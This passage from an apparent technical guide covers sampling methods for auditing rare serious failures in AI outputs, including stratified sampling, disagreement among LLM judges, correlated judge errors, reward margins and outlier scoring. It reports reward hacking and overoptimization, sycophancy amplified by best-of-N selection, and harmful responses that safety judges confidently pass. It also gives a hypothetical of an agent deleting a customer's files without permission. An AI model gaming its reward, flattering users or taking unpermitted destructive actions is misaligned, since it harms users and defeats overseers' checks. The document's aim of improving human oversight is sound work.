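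Poor predictions can make this estimate worse than one from human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the scores by a factor λ, estimated from the labeled sample, so that weak scores count for less. With enough labels, PPI++ is never worse than ignoring the scores. With few labels, estimating λ adds error of its own. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a version that estimates λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other half. For normally distributed data, this version helps only if the correlation between scores and labels is above 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is about 0.21 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 2,000.

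Prediction-powered inference usually assumes that people label a simple random sample. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines it with weighted sampling, so that people label more of the items the model is likely to get wrong. The estimator divides each correction by the item's inclusion probability, as Horvitz and Thompson did. An item's best inclusion probability is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that kind of item. This gives Neyman allocation again in the running example, with its two risk levels and the stratum failure rates as scores.

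Active sampling is vulnerable to overconfident models, because sampling an item with a large error and a tiny inclusion probability shifts the estimate a lot. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. When they deliberately trained the model on little data, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling. They propose mixing the two, with more uniform sampling when the model's estimates of its own errors look unreliable. In the survey test, the mixture did better than either method alone, and they proved that in large samples it is never worse than uniform sampling.

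### Gains from sampling and gains from correction

A company that already uses detector scores to choose its sample may gain little by using them again to correct the result. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from each use separately, on three datasets of human preferences between responses and on human checks of 19 question-answering systems. They hid the human labels and revealed only those each method selected, usually a quarter of the total.

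Sorting items into ten bins by score and sampling each bin proportionally reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value). Without the bins, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for some question-answering systems. Because the bins had already captured most of the useful information in the scores, even the best possible linear correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.00% to 5.27%.

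Unequal allocation had much larger effects. Giving more reviews to the bins where the automatic scores predicted the most varied human verdicts reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scorer gave the answers in the top bin a nearly 100% chance of being supported by their sources, so the rule cut that bin's reviews from 25 to five. People judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. Making the scorer's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

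An adapted version of the robust method from Li and colleagues beat its own uniform control for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling within score bins for only four. Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore suggest starting with proportional sampling within score bins and a plain weighted average of the human labels. I expect many review teams would also find this easier to explain.

*Active testing* means estimating a model's accuracy from a small, well-chosen set of test questions. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning. They sorted the questions into five strata by this measure and labeled more questions from the strata where the smaller model was less consistent. With 70 labels, the mean squared error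 was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. Matching the precision of uniform sampling took 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average).

Giving each question its own weight didn't work in the researchers' tests. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger model, which gave those questions very small inclusion probabilities and very large weights. Stratifying avoids this because all questions in a stratum share one weight. They also added a constant to the allocation formula so that strata where the smaller model seemed certain still got a reasonable number of labels.

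The savings can also be small. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates how many human reviews a study needs when an AI judge rates every item and people rate only some. It compares reviewing all items at the same rate with reviewing more of the items on which the AI judge predicts human ratings poorly. The second design saves at most 12.9% of human reviews, which happens when the AI ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other. With 60% and 30%, it saves just over 2%. Choosing the wrong rates can increase the number of reviews by much more than these savings. In one example, the best design needs 94 human reviews, while another with the same precision needs 195.

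Gains also depend on what the labels are for. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues used them to measure how closely an AI judge agrees with people, and improved the precision of that measurement by up to 41% over random selection.

### When failures are rare

Most of these experiments measured common outcomes, such as wrong answers or preferences between two responses. To see what happens with rarer ones, take a detector that flags 1% of outputs and catches 60% of failures, as in the running example, and change only the base rate. The table assumes 2,000 reviews:

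| Base rate | Variance saved by proportional allocation | Variance saved by Neyman allocation | Standard error under Neyman allocation, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 54% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.35% | 50% | 158% |

The benefit of proportional allocation almost disappears when failures are this rare. It works by removing the variation between strata, but nearly all the variation is within them. Even in the high-risk stratum, 99.4% of outputs are fine. Neyman allocation still halves the variance, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the typical error is more than one and a half times the rate the company is trying to measure.

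Prediction-powered inference does much worse if it uses the flags as scores. The detector flags 100,000 outputs, of which 99,400 are fine, so it disagrees with reviewers on about 1% of outputs, a hundred times the base rate. The resulting standard error is 0.22 percentage points, ten times what it would be without the detector. With the ideal λ, PPI++ would reduce the variance by 0.35%, the same as proportional allocation and equivalent to adding about seven reviews to the 2,000.

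In practice the company would have to estimate λ from its labels, and a monthly sample of 2,000 would contain a flagged failure only about one month in nine. The exact formula from Mani and colleagues gives a variance about 6% higher than with human labels alone. The rule of thumb for normally distributed data instead predicts a small gain, because the correlation between flags and failures is 0.06.

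Weighted sampling can do far better when the detector misses almost nothing. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) tested ways of estimating a classifier's F1 score, which combines its precision and recall. The paper's method updates the sampling weights after each batch of labels. In one test, about 1 in 1,000 pairs of product records referred to the same product. Simple random sampling and proportional stratified sampling both had at least ten times the mean squared error of the weighted methods. Random and proportional sampling were competitive only when the classes were more balanced.

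In the running example, suppose the detector were good enough that the top 1% of outputs contained 990 of the 1,000 serious failures instead of 600. Neyman allocation would then give a standard error of about 440 failures a month, which is precise enough to notice a large increase. But the company would have to check that its detector was this good by looking for failures the detector missed among the 9.9 million ordinary outputs.

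If the company can run the model again, it can also make failures more common before sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which generates responses from a less safe model and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful ones. The main difficulty is building a less safe model that fails in the same ways as the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) likewise amplifies a specified failure, so that people or programs can measure it where it is common and infer the rate where it is rare. Without amplification, 2,000 runs per model typically contained no failures, and comparing a model's failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand runs. Both methods estimate the rate of an already defined failure on already chosen prompts,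 so the company can't use either to choose which of last month's 10 million outputs to read.

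## Sampling where judges disagree

When two judges give opposite verdicts on the same output, at least one is wrong. Sampling by disagreement means having people review these outputs. A company with more than one judge can do this without labels. The idea comes from active learning, which aims to improve a classifier, and it works much less well for finding rare failures.

### Uncertainty sampling and query by committee

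Uncertainty sampling goes back to Lewis and Gale's *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). They trained classifiers to recognize ten rare news topics from headlines. Each topic covered between 0.07% and 0.5% of the 319,463 training headlines. They started each classifier with three known examples of its topic, then repeatedly added labels for the four headlines it classified with the least certainty and retrained it.

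With 999 labeled headlines, these classifiers usually did about as well as or better than ones trained on the full set, though no method worked well on the rarest topic. Random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to do as well. Labeling the highest-scoring headlines, the obvious way to find headlines on a topic, also produced worse classifiers.

Lewis and Gale noted that without the three starting examples, random sampling might take a long time to turn up a rare topic. In the running example, random review would take 15 months on average to find three serious failures.

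A single classifier can also be confidently wrong, and uncertainty sampling will miss those mistakes. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) had already proposed training several models on the same labeled data and having a person label items on which the models split evenly between yes and no.

Seung and colleagues illustrated this with a guessing game. A hidden threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and each query reveals whether a chosen number is above or below it. Any threshold that fits the answers so far is a possible model. A query rules out some of these models only when they disagree about the chosen number, and the best query rules out half. Ten queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, shrink that range to 1/1,024 of its original width, while ten random queries leave about a sixth of it on average.

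A classifier learns most from items on which the candidate models disagree, because whichever label a person gives, some of those models must have been wrong. The theory behind this assumes that the labels contain no errors and that one of the candidate models is perfect. Neither assumption is likely to hold for human judgments of harm.

### Vote entropy

With more than two judges, there are degrees of disagreement. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, measured it with vote entropy. If V(c) of the k judges choose label c, then

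vote entropy = −(1/log m) × sum over labels of (V(c)/k) × log(V(c)/k)

where m is the number of judges or the number of possible labels, whichever is smaller. Labels with no votes add nothing. Vote entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when m labels each get exactly the same number of votes. If three judges can each flag or pass an output, a two-to-one split has a vote entropy of 0.92.

Disagreement between models is different from uncertainty within each one, as Argamon-Engelson and Dagan showed with an example about colored coins. Four models estimate that a red coin lands heads 55%, 55%, 60% and 60% of the time. They all predict heads, so the vote entropy is 0. Their predictions will often be wrong, but more flips probably wouldn't change them. For a blue coin, the estimates are 45%, 45%, 55% and 55%. The models split evenly between heads and tails, so the vote entropy is 1, and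 more flips would help show which side to bet on.

Someone training a model should have people review the outputs on which judges disagree. If the goal is to find failures, a person should also read an output that every judge gives a 55% chance of being a serious failure, even though the judges agree.

Committees can be small. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan got excellent results with only two models when they trained a program to label words by part of speech. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that committees of two or three have worked well in other studies too.

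### Language models as judges

A committee for reviewing model outputs can consist of several AI models, or of one model that judges each output several times. A one-model committee is easier to set up, but it mainly shows where that model is inconsistent, so it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. A company can also have one judge review each output once, and send the output to a stronger judge or a person when the first judge's confidence is low.

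*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combined repeated answers with escalation. Its judges predicted which of two responses people would prefer. In the main tests, each judge answered five times, with different examples of human choices in the prompt each time. Where the data allowed, each set of examples came from a different person, so that the five answers imitated five annotators. The judge's confidence was the average probability it gave to the response it preferred overall, so confidence was low when the imitated annotators disagreed.

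To decide how much confidence was enough, Jung and colleagues used about 500 comparisons that people had already labeled. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step, each time calculating an upper limit on how often the judge would disagree with people. They stopped before this limit exceeded the rate they would accept.

Each comparison went first to a small, cheap model. If that model wasn't confident enough, the comparison went to a stronger one, and then to GPT-4, the strongest of the three. If GPT-4 wasn't confident enough either, the system gave no verdict. In a review program, people would read these cases.

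Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people on a set of summaries. The system gave verdicts on 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value gave verdicts on 89.6% of comparisons but met the target in only 42% of splits. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the system gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of splits. GPT-4 alone, with no option to abstain, agreed with people about 78% of the time.

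A guarantee of average agreement is almost no evidence that a judge catches rare failures. In the running example, a judge that passed every output would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.99% of the time and never find a failure. The company would need a guarantee about failures specifically. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses no more than 5% of failures, it would have to test the judge on at least 59 known failures and see no misses. Finding that many through random review would take about 25 years.

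Escalation can also overwhelm reviewers. If a judge is unsure about just 1% of the company's outputs, it will escalate 100,000 a month, fifty times the review budget.

### Three judges in the running example

Suppose the company runs three AI judges on all 10 million outputs. Each judge catches 80% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, and their mistakes are independent. All three judges then flag 51.2% of the failures (0.8³), and all three miss 0.8% (0.2³).

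| Judges that flag the output | Serious failures | Acceptable outputs | Precision | Failures found in 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 10 | 98% | 512 (in only 522 reviews) |
| 2 | 384 | 2,970 | 11% | 229 |
| 1 | 96 | 294,000 | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| 0 | 8 | 9.7 million | 0.00008% | 0.002 |

The judges disagree on 480 failures and about 297,000 acceptable outputs. If people review 2,000 of these disputed outputs at random, they will find about three failures. This is a lift of 16, but the company would find more failures by reviewing a single judge's flags, since 2,000 of those would contain about 16.

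Disputed outputs are a poor choice for human review because nearly all of them are one judge's false alarm. Choosing those with the highest vote entropy doesn't help, because with three judges the entropy is 0.92 whether one or two of them flag an output. An output that two judges flag is about 350 times as likely to be a serious failure as one that only a single judge flags.

Reviewers should therefore read the unanimous flags first. This takes 522 reviews and finds 512 failures. If they use the other 1,478 reviews on outputs that two judges flagged, they will find about 169 more, for a total of 681. If the company already blocks or investigates unanimous flags automatically, reviewers can start with the outputs that two judges flagged.

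### When judges make the same mistakes

These results depend heavily on the judges making independent mistakes. If all three miss the same 20% of failures, 200 failures a month will get past every judge instead of eight. The judges will then never disagree about a failure, so every disputed output will be a false alarm.

Shared false alarms also make unanimous flags less useful. Suppose all three judges wrongly flag the same 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs, while their other mistakes remain independent and each judge still wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs overall. There will now be about 10,000 unanimous false alarms, and reviewing 2,000 unanimous flags will find about 97 failures. Reviewing 2,000 outputs that exactly two judges flagged would find about 275. The company can check for shared false alarms by having people read a hundred or so outputs from each group before it decides which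 group to review first.

For two judges, the effect of shared blind spots follows from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for false claims that two models both accept. If the judges miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the failures, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

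If two judges each miss 20% of failures, both miss 4% when their mistakes are independent, 8% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.25, and 20% when it is 1. A second judge whose mistakes are less correlated with the first's isn't necessarily better. In the 0.25 case, replacing the second judge with one that misses 30% of failures but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the first would still leave about 8% missed by both.

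Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

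Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company, which is a reason not to rely only on judges from the same family as the model under review.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model nearly always disagreed. But presumably one of the 15 models often disagrees when the majority is right, too.

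Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

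k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

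Disagreement still helped somewhat in finding errors. The panel's majority was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items and 63.1% of the 681 disputed ones. A reviewer who read every disputed item would find about 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but would have to read 68% of all items and would find only 1.3 times as many errors as in a random sample of the same size.

Using models from different developers seems to help less than one might expect. In Kohli's main test, the three pairs of judges with the most correlated errors each combined judges from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and compared pairs of models within the same family to pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors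 was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

### Looking for errors the judges share

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They gave each model two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, and asked about each separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

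The company could likewise ask each judge, in separate prompts, whether an output is acceptable and whether it is a serious failure. If the judges answer yes to both, the output would be worth reading. But a judge that consistently treats a failure as acceptable will pass this test, so the company can't assume that consistent answers are correct.

Another option is to rank the outputs the judges agree on by how likely they are to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two probes had accepted. Averaged by dataset, 31% to 48% of the tenth it ranked most likely to be false were false, compared with 5% to 18% of all the accepted claims. The detector did much worse on datasets it hadn't trained on. More accurate probes, which had learned only to tell true claims from false ones, did better than the detector. For a company with money for one more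 judge, this suggests choosing the most accurate one available, even if another differs more from its current judges.

### When people disagree

Human reviewers disagree too, but their errors seem more independent than those of AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

People and AI judges also tend to find some of the same cases difficult. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels for each chatbot comparison. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer on comparisons where the system gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% where it abstained. So some of the cases an uncertain AI judge escalates will also be hard for people to settle.

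If reviewers disagree because one of them made a mistake, more reviews will help. Three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, independently, will reach the right majority verdict 97% of the time. But suppose the rule is unclear, and 55% of all qualified reviewers would call an output a serious failure. A panel of three would then call it a failure 57% of the time, depending on who was on the panel. More reviews would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from the unclear rule.

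Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and then restores them from a backup. One reviewer calls this grave harm because the agent had no permission, and another calls it acceptable because the customer lost nothing. Both have read the transcript correctly, but the company's rule doesn't specify whether harm that the agent reverses counts. The company can find gaps like this by having two people review some outputs independently and give their reasons. If many disputes involve the same rule, the company should clarify it and have people relabel the affected outputs.

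An unclear rule can affect the failure count more than sampling error does. If a system produces 1,000 obvious serious failures a month and 5,000 outputs that the rule doesn't clearly classify, the company has either 1,000 or 6,000 serious failures a month, depending on how it rewrites the rule.

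## Sampling by reward margin

Many developers already have another kind of judge, the reward model they used in training. A company could choose outputs for review by the reward model's scores, or by the reward margin, which is the gap between its scores for two responses to the same prompt.

### How a reward model learns

To train a reward model, a developer shows people two responses to the same prompt and records which one they choose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

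P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

A margin of 0 means a 50% chance, a margin of 0.2 means 55%, and a margin of 4 means 98%. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.02 if the chosen response scored 4 points higher, 0.60 if it scored 0.2 higher, and 4.02 if it scored 4 lower. Training therefore corrects confident mistakes the most, if the labeled pairs include them.

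Because the formula uses only differences within a prompt, adding 10 to every score for one prompt would change none of its predictions. A very low score can therefore reflect the prompt rather than the response. Margins avoid this problem, but they need a second response, and most products give users only one. The company in the running example would have to generate and score another 10 million responses a month. (In software testing, "margin" usually means the gap between a classifier's two highest class probabilities, which is a different quantity.)

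### What different margins select

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' margins in favor of the response the person chose. When one user asked for a singer's home address, the margin between refusing and supplying an address was 9.16. When another wanted help with a running routine, both responses just asked what kind of running or program the user had in mind, and the margin was 0.0027.

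For about a quarter of the pairs, the average margin was negative, meaning the reward models scored the response the person had rejected higher. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Reviewing the pairs with the most negative margins is therefore a good way to find labeling mistakes, but it works only for pairs a person has already labeled.

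| Selected for review | What people will mostly read | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small margins | Responses of similar appeal | Failures with a clear score advantage |
| Large margins against a human choice | Wrong labels and reward-model errors | Anything without a human label |
| Very low scores | Responses that resemble known bad ones | Failures that look good |
| Very high scores | Good responses and convincing imitations | Failures with ordinary scores |
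| Wide spread across reward models | Extreme or unfamiliar cases | Mistakes the models share |

Choosing by spread is a form of sampling by disagreement that uses scores instead of votes. In Wang and colleagues' data, the ten models' margins varied most at both extremes, so choosing pairs with a wide spread also selected some on which the models agreed about the winner. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models often give different scores to equally good responses, even though the best ones match human preferences on 94% and 84% of the pairs in two standard benchmarks.

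### Choosing pairs for training

Most experiments with margins are about training. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's implicit score depends on how much more likely it has become since training began. The researchers labeled the pairs with the largest margins, hoping to find ones the model had ranked confidently but wrongly, and the selected batches contained many of these.

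With 256 labels on a movie-review task, a model trained on pairs chosen by reward margin beat the original model 82% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on randomly chosen pairs. With 768 labels, the gap narrowed to 90% versus 88%. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results, and the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

This rule is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, which chooses the smallest margins. *CoAct* (2026) uses the same method as a baseline but describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty. Anyone comparing results on margins should check whether the researchers chose the largest or the smallest.

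The advantage over random choice hasn't held up well on newer models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues chose prompts with unpredictable responses and then the pairs with the largest margins. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found little consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The method did make one fragile model, Gemma-2B, more stable. With two of the judges, the model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on standard benchmarks after training on random pairs, and almost nothing after training on selected ones.

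When the pairs already have labels, it matters a lot whether the margin favors the labeled winner. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with quality scores. Models trained on the pairs with the largest margins in favor of the labeled winner beat a reference model 91% of the time. The win rate was 83% for random pairs, 73% for pairs with margins near zero, and 26% for pairs with the largest margins against the labeled winner.

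On Anthropic's dialogue data, though, choosing the pairs with the largest positive margins from the same reward model worked slightly worse than choosing at random. This reward model's margins were only weakly correlated with those from a DPO-trained model. Deng and colleagues therefore kept pairs with large margins from both models, and training on a tenth of UltraFeedback chosen this way gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

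Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that DPO worked worse on pairs with small score gaps, but that those pairs became useful when the model learned to imitate the better response instead.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared selection rules for two purposes, fine-tuning a language model and training a reward model. For each prompt they collected responses from 30 models, selected a pair and had an AI judge label it. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1:

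| Pairs selected | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap, with random variation (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for training the language model and, after allowing for variation between runs, no better for training the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues instead that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label, and reports that choosing them produced more accurate reward models. Both results could be right for the methods tested. But all these experiments measured how good a model became after training, and a set of pairs can be excellent for training without containing any serious failures.

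### Why small margins are a poor guide for audits

A small margin means the reward model predicts people would be split between two responses. Usually the split is a matter of taste, as with the two replies about running. Reviewers will find more failures in such pairs than in a random sample only if failures are more common among them.

Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the model recommends a fatal dose in a friendly, well-organized reply. A second response tells the user to ask a pharmacist. If the reward model scores the fatal advice 4 points higher, a reviewer who reads only pairs with small margins will never see it. If both responses recommend the fatal dose, the margin may be close to zero, but the pair will be mixed in with a huge number of harmless pairs whose margins are just as small.

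It makes more sense to subtract the alternative's score from the score of the response the user received, and to review the strongly negative results, than to review the largest margins regardless of direction. The latter would also include every good response that easily beat a bad alternative. A strongly negative result means the reward model rated the response the user received much worse than one the system could have given. This margin is probably the most useful for finding failures, but it finds only the kinds the reward model can recognize.

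The closest evidence on confident mistakes comes from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Only verdicts with less than 93% confidence went to a stronger judge. Of 267 harmful responses in a public test set, Jev judged 30 (11%) harmless with at least 93% confidence, so the stronger judge would never have seen them. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced this share to 1.9% but sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge. A reward model that combines safety, helpfulness and style in one score would presumably miss more harmful responses.

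### Why failures can have high scores

Developers train models to produce high-reward responses, which changes where the remaining failures are. In overoptimization, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) demonstrated this using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then declined as optimization against a second reward model continued.

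Overoptimization can also happen without any training. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. With N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so scoring errors there matter much more than errors elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step mathematical answer that was wrong but scored higher than 99.8% of responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces overoptimization mainly to errors among the highest scores.

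High scores are still usually a good sign. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks. The top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. With one reward model, InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that picking the highest-scoring of several responses (best-of-N) makes sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, more common when it is overrepresented among the highest scores.

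Gui and colleagues also worked out when high scores stop being reliable. If scoring errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to quality, higher-scoring responses are always better on average. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme enough score is no guide to quality. And if bad responses have more variable scores than good ones, most of the very highest-scoring responses can be bad.

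To try the last case in the running example, suppose scores are comparable across prompts and normally distributed. Acceptable outputs average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and serious failures average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. About 318 outputs then score above 6, and about 1.4 of them are failures, a lift of 42. About 476 outputs score below −2, and 159 of them are failures, a lift of more than 3,000. The company should therefore read the lowest-scoring outputs first.

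Now suppose the company stops its system from giving any response that scores below 2. This removes 841 of the 1,000 failures, including all those that were easy to find. Of the 159 that remain, 136 score between 2 and 4, among almost 5 million acceptable outputs. Outputs with the highest scores still fail most often, but they include only one or two failures. After successful training, the reward model may therefore be of little use for finding the remaining failures.

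Lee and colleagues observed something similar when they used Jev's probabilities as the training reward. In their main run, responses that Jev confidently passed but a second safety classifier judged harmful fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. In most runs, however, they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses. When the reward was a simple pass or fail, they became more common, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related pattern in models that work with images. Outputs whose rewards had risen in training failed an independent check more often than outputs in general.

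A second classifier may help find these cases. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from late in training. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but the second classifier flagged, people judged 13.3% to be harmful (95% interval 5% to 23%). Where both models passed the response, the estimate was 0.1%. This suggests reading high-reward outputs that a separate safety classifier flags, although the two people often disagreed and never both labeled as harmful the same response that Jev had confidently passed. Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of ten responses that Jev confidently passed and the final human label marked as harmful.

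### Testing margins on serious failures

No published study appears to have measured how well sampling by reward margin finds rare serious failures in ordinary use. A company could measure this by reviewing a random sample of outputs from each margin band, much as Gui and colleagues measured correctness at each score rank.

The company would generate one alternative for each of its 10 million outputs and subtract the alternative's score from the original's to get the margin. It could then take the 1% of outputs with the most negative margins, the 1% with margins closest to zero and the 1% with the most positive margins. People would read 2,000 random outputs from each band without knowing which band an output came from. This would take three months of the review budget.

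Each band has 100,000 outputs. If one band contained half of all serious failures, its failure rate would be 0.5% and reviewers would find about ten. If they found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.15% on the rate. That is 150 of the month's 1,000 failures, so the band's lift would be at most 15. Ruling out a lift above 2 would take 15,000 reviews per band with no serious failures, but a lift that small would hardly be worth using.

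An easier check is to calculate margins for serious failures the company already knows about, from user complaints or past incidents, and see which bands they fall in. This gives little information about failures nobody has noticed, which may well have different margins. The company would also need to repeat either test after training against the reward model, since training can move failures from one band to another.

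## Sampling outputs that look unusual

Disagreement and reward margins rely on models that can already identify some bad outputs. A company can also have people read the outputs that differ most from the rest, without specifying what might be wrong with them.

### Scoring how unusual an output is

A language model first turns each output into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar numbers, so a program can treat the outputs as points in space and measure the distances between them.

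The simplest outlier score is the distance to an output's k-th nearest neighbor. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) used k = 3, so a text scored high if its third-closest neighbor was far away. This score tends to be higher for topics on which outputs vary a lot. Suppose replies about tax forms usually lie 0.1 from their neighbors, and poems 0.4. A tax reply that lies 0.4 from its neighbors is odd, but it gets the same score as an ordinary poem. The local outlier factor instead compares the density of outputs around an output with the density around its neighbors. It gives the tax reply a score of about 4 and the poem about 1.

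A program can also sort the outputs into clusters and measure each one's distance from the center of its cluster, or from a reference set such as the model's training data or last month's outputs. The choice of measure matters when a failure repeats. If the 50,000 invented quotations described earlier resemble one another, each has many close neighbors and looks ordinary. With k = 3, three near-copies are enough to make a failure look ordinary. Comparing outputs with those from before the update could still reveal the quotations, if inventing them changes the embedding.

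Xiao and Fan tested ten general-purpose detectors with 33 embeddings on twelve datasets. They trained the detectors only on normal texts, then used them to score a mix of normal and anomalous texts. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal text, so 50% is no better than guessing. When the anomalies were encyclopedia entries on a different kind of subject, the detectors averaged 98% with the best embedding. When the normal texts were positive movie reviews and the anomalies were negative ones, the detectors averaged 56% with the best embedding. Detectors based on deep learning did no better than simple ones like nearest-neighbor distance.

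If scores in the running example follow normal distributions with equal spread, reviewers who read the 2,000 most unusual outputs would find, on average, about 110 serious failures at an AUROC of 95%, but only 0.4 at 55%. Many serious failures are probably closer to the movie reviews, since a fatal dose and a safe one can differ by a single digit.

### Odd behavior in agent transcripts

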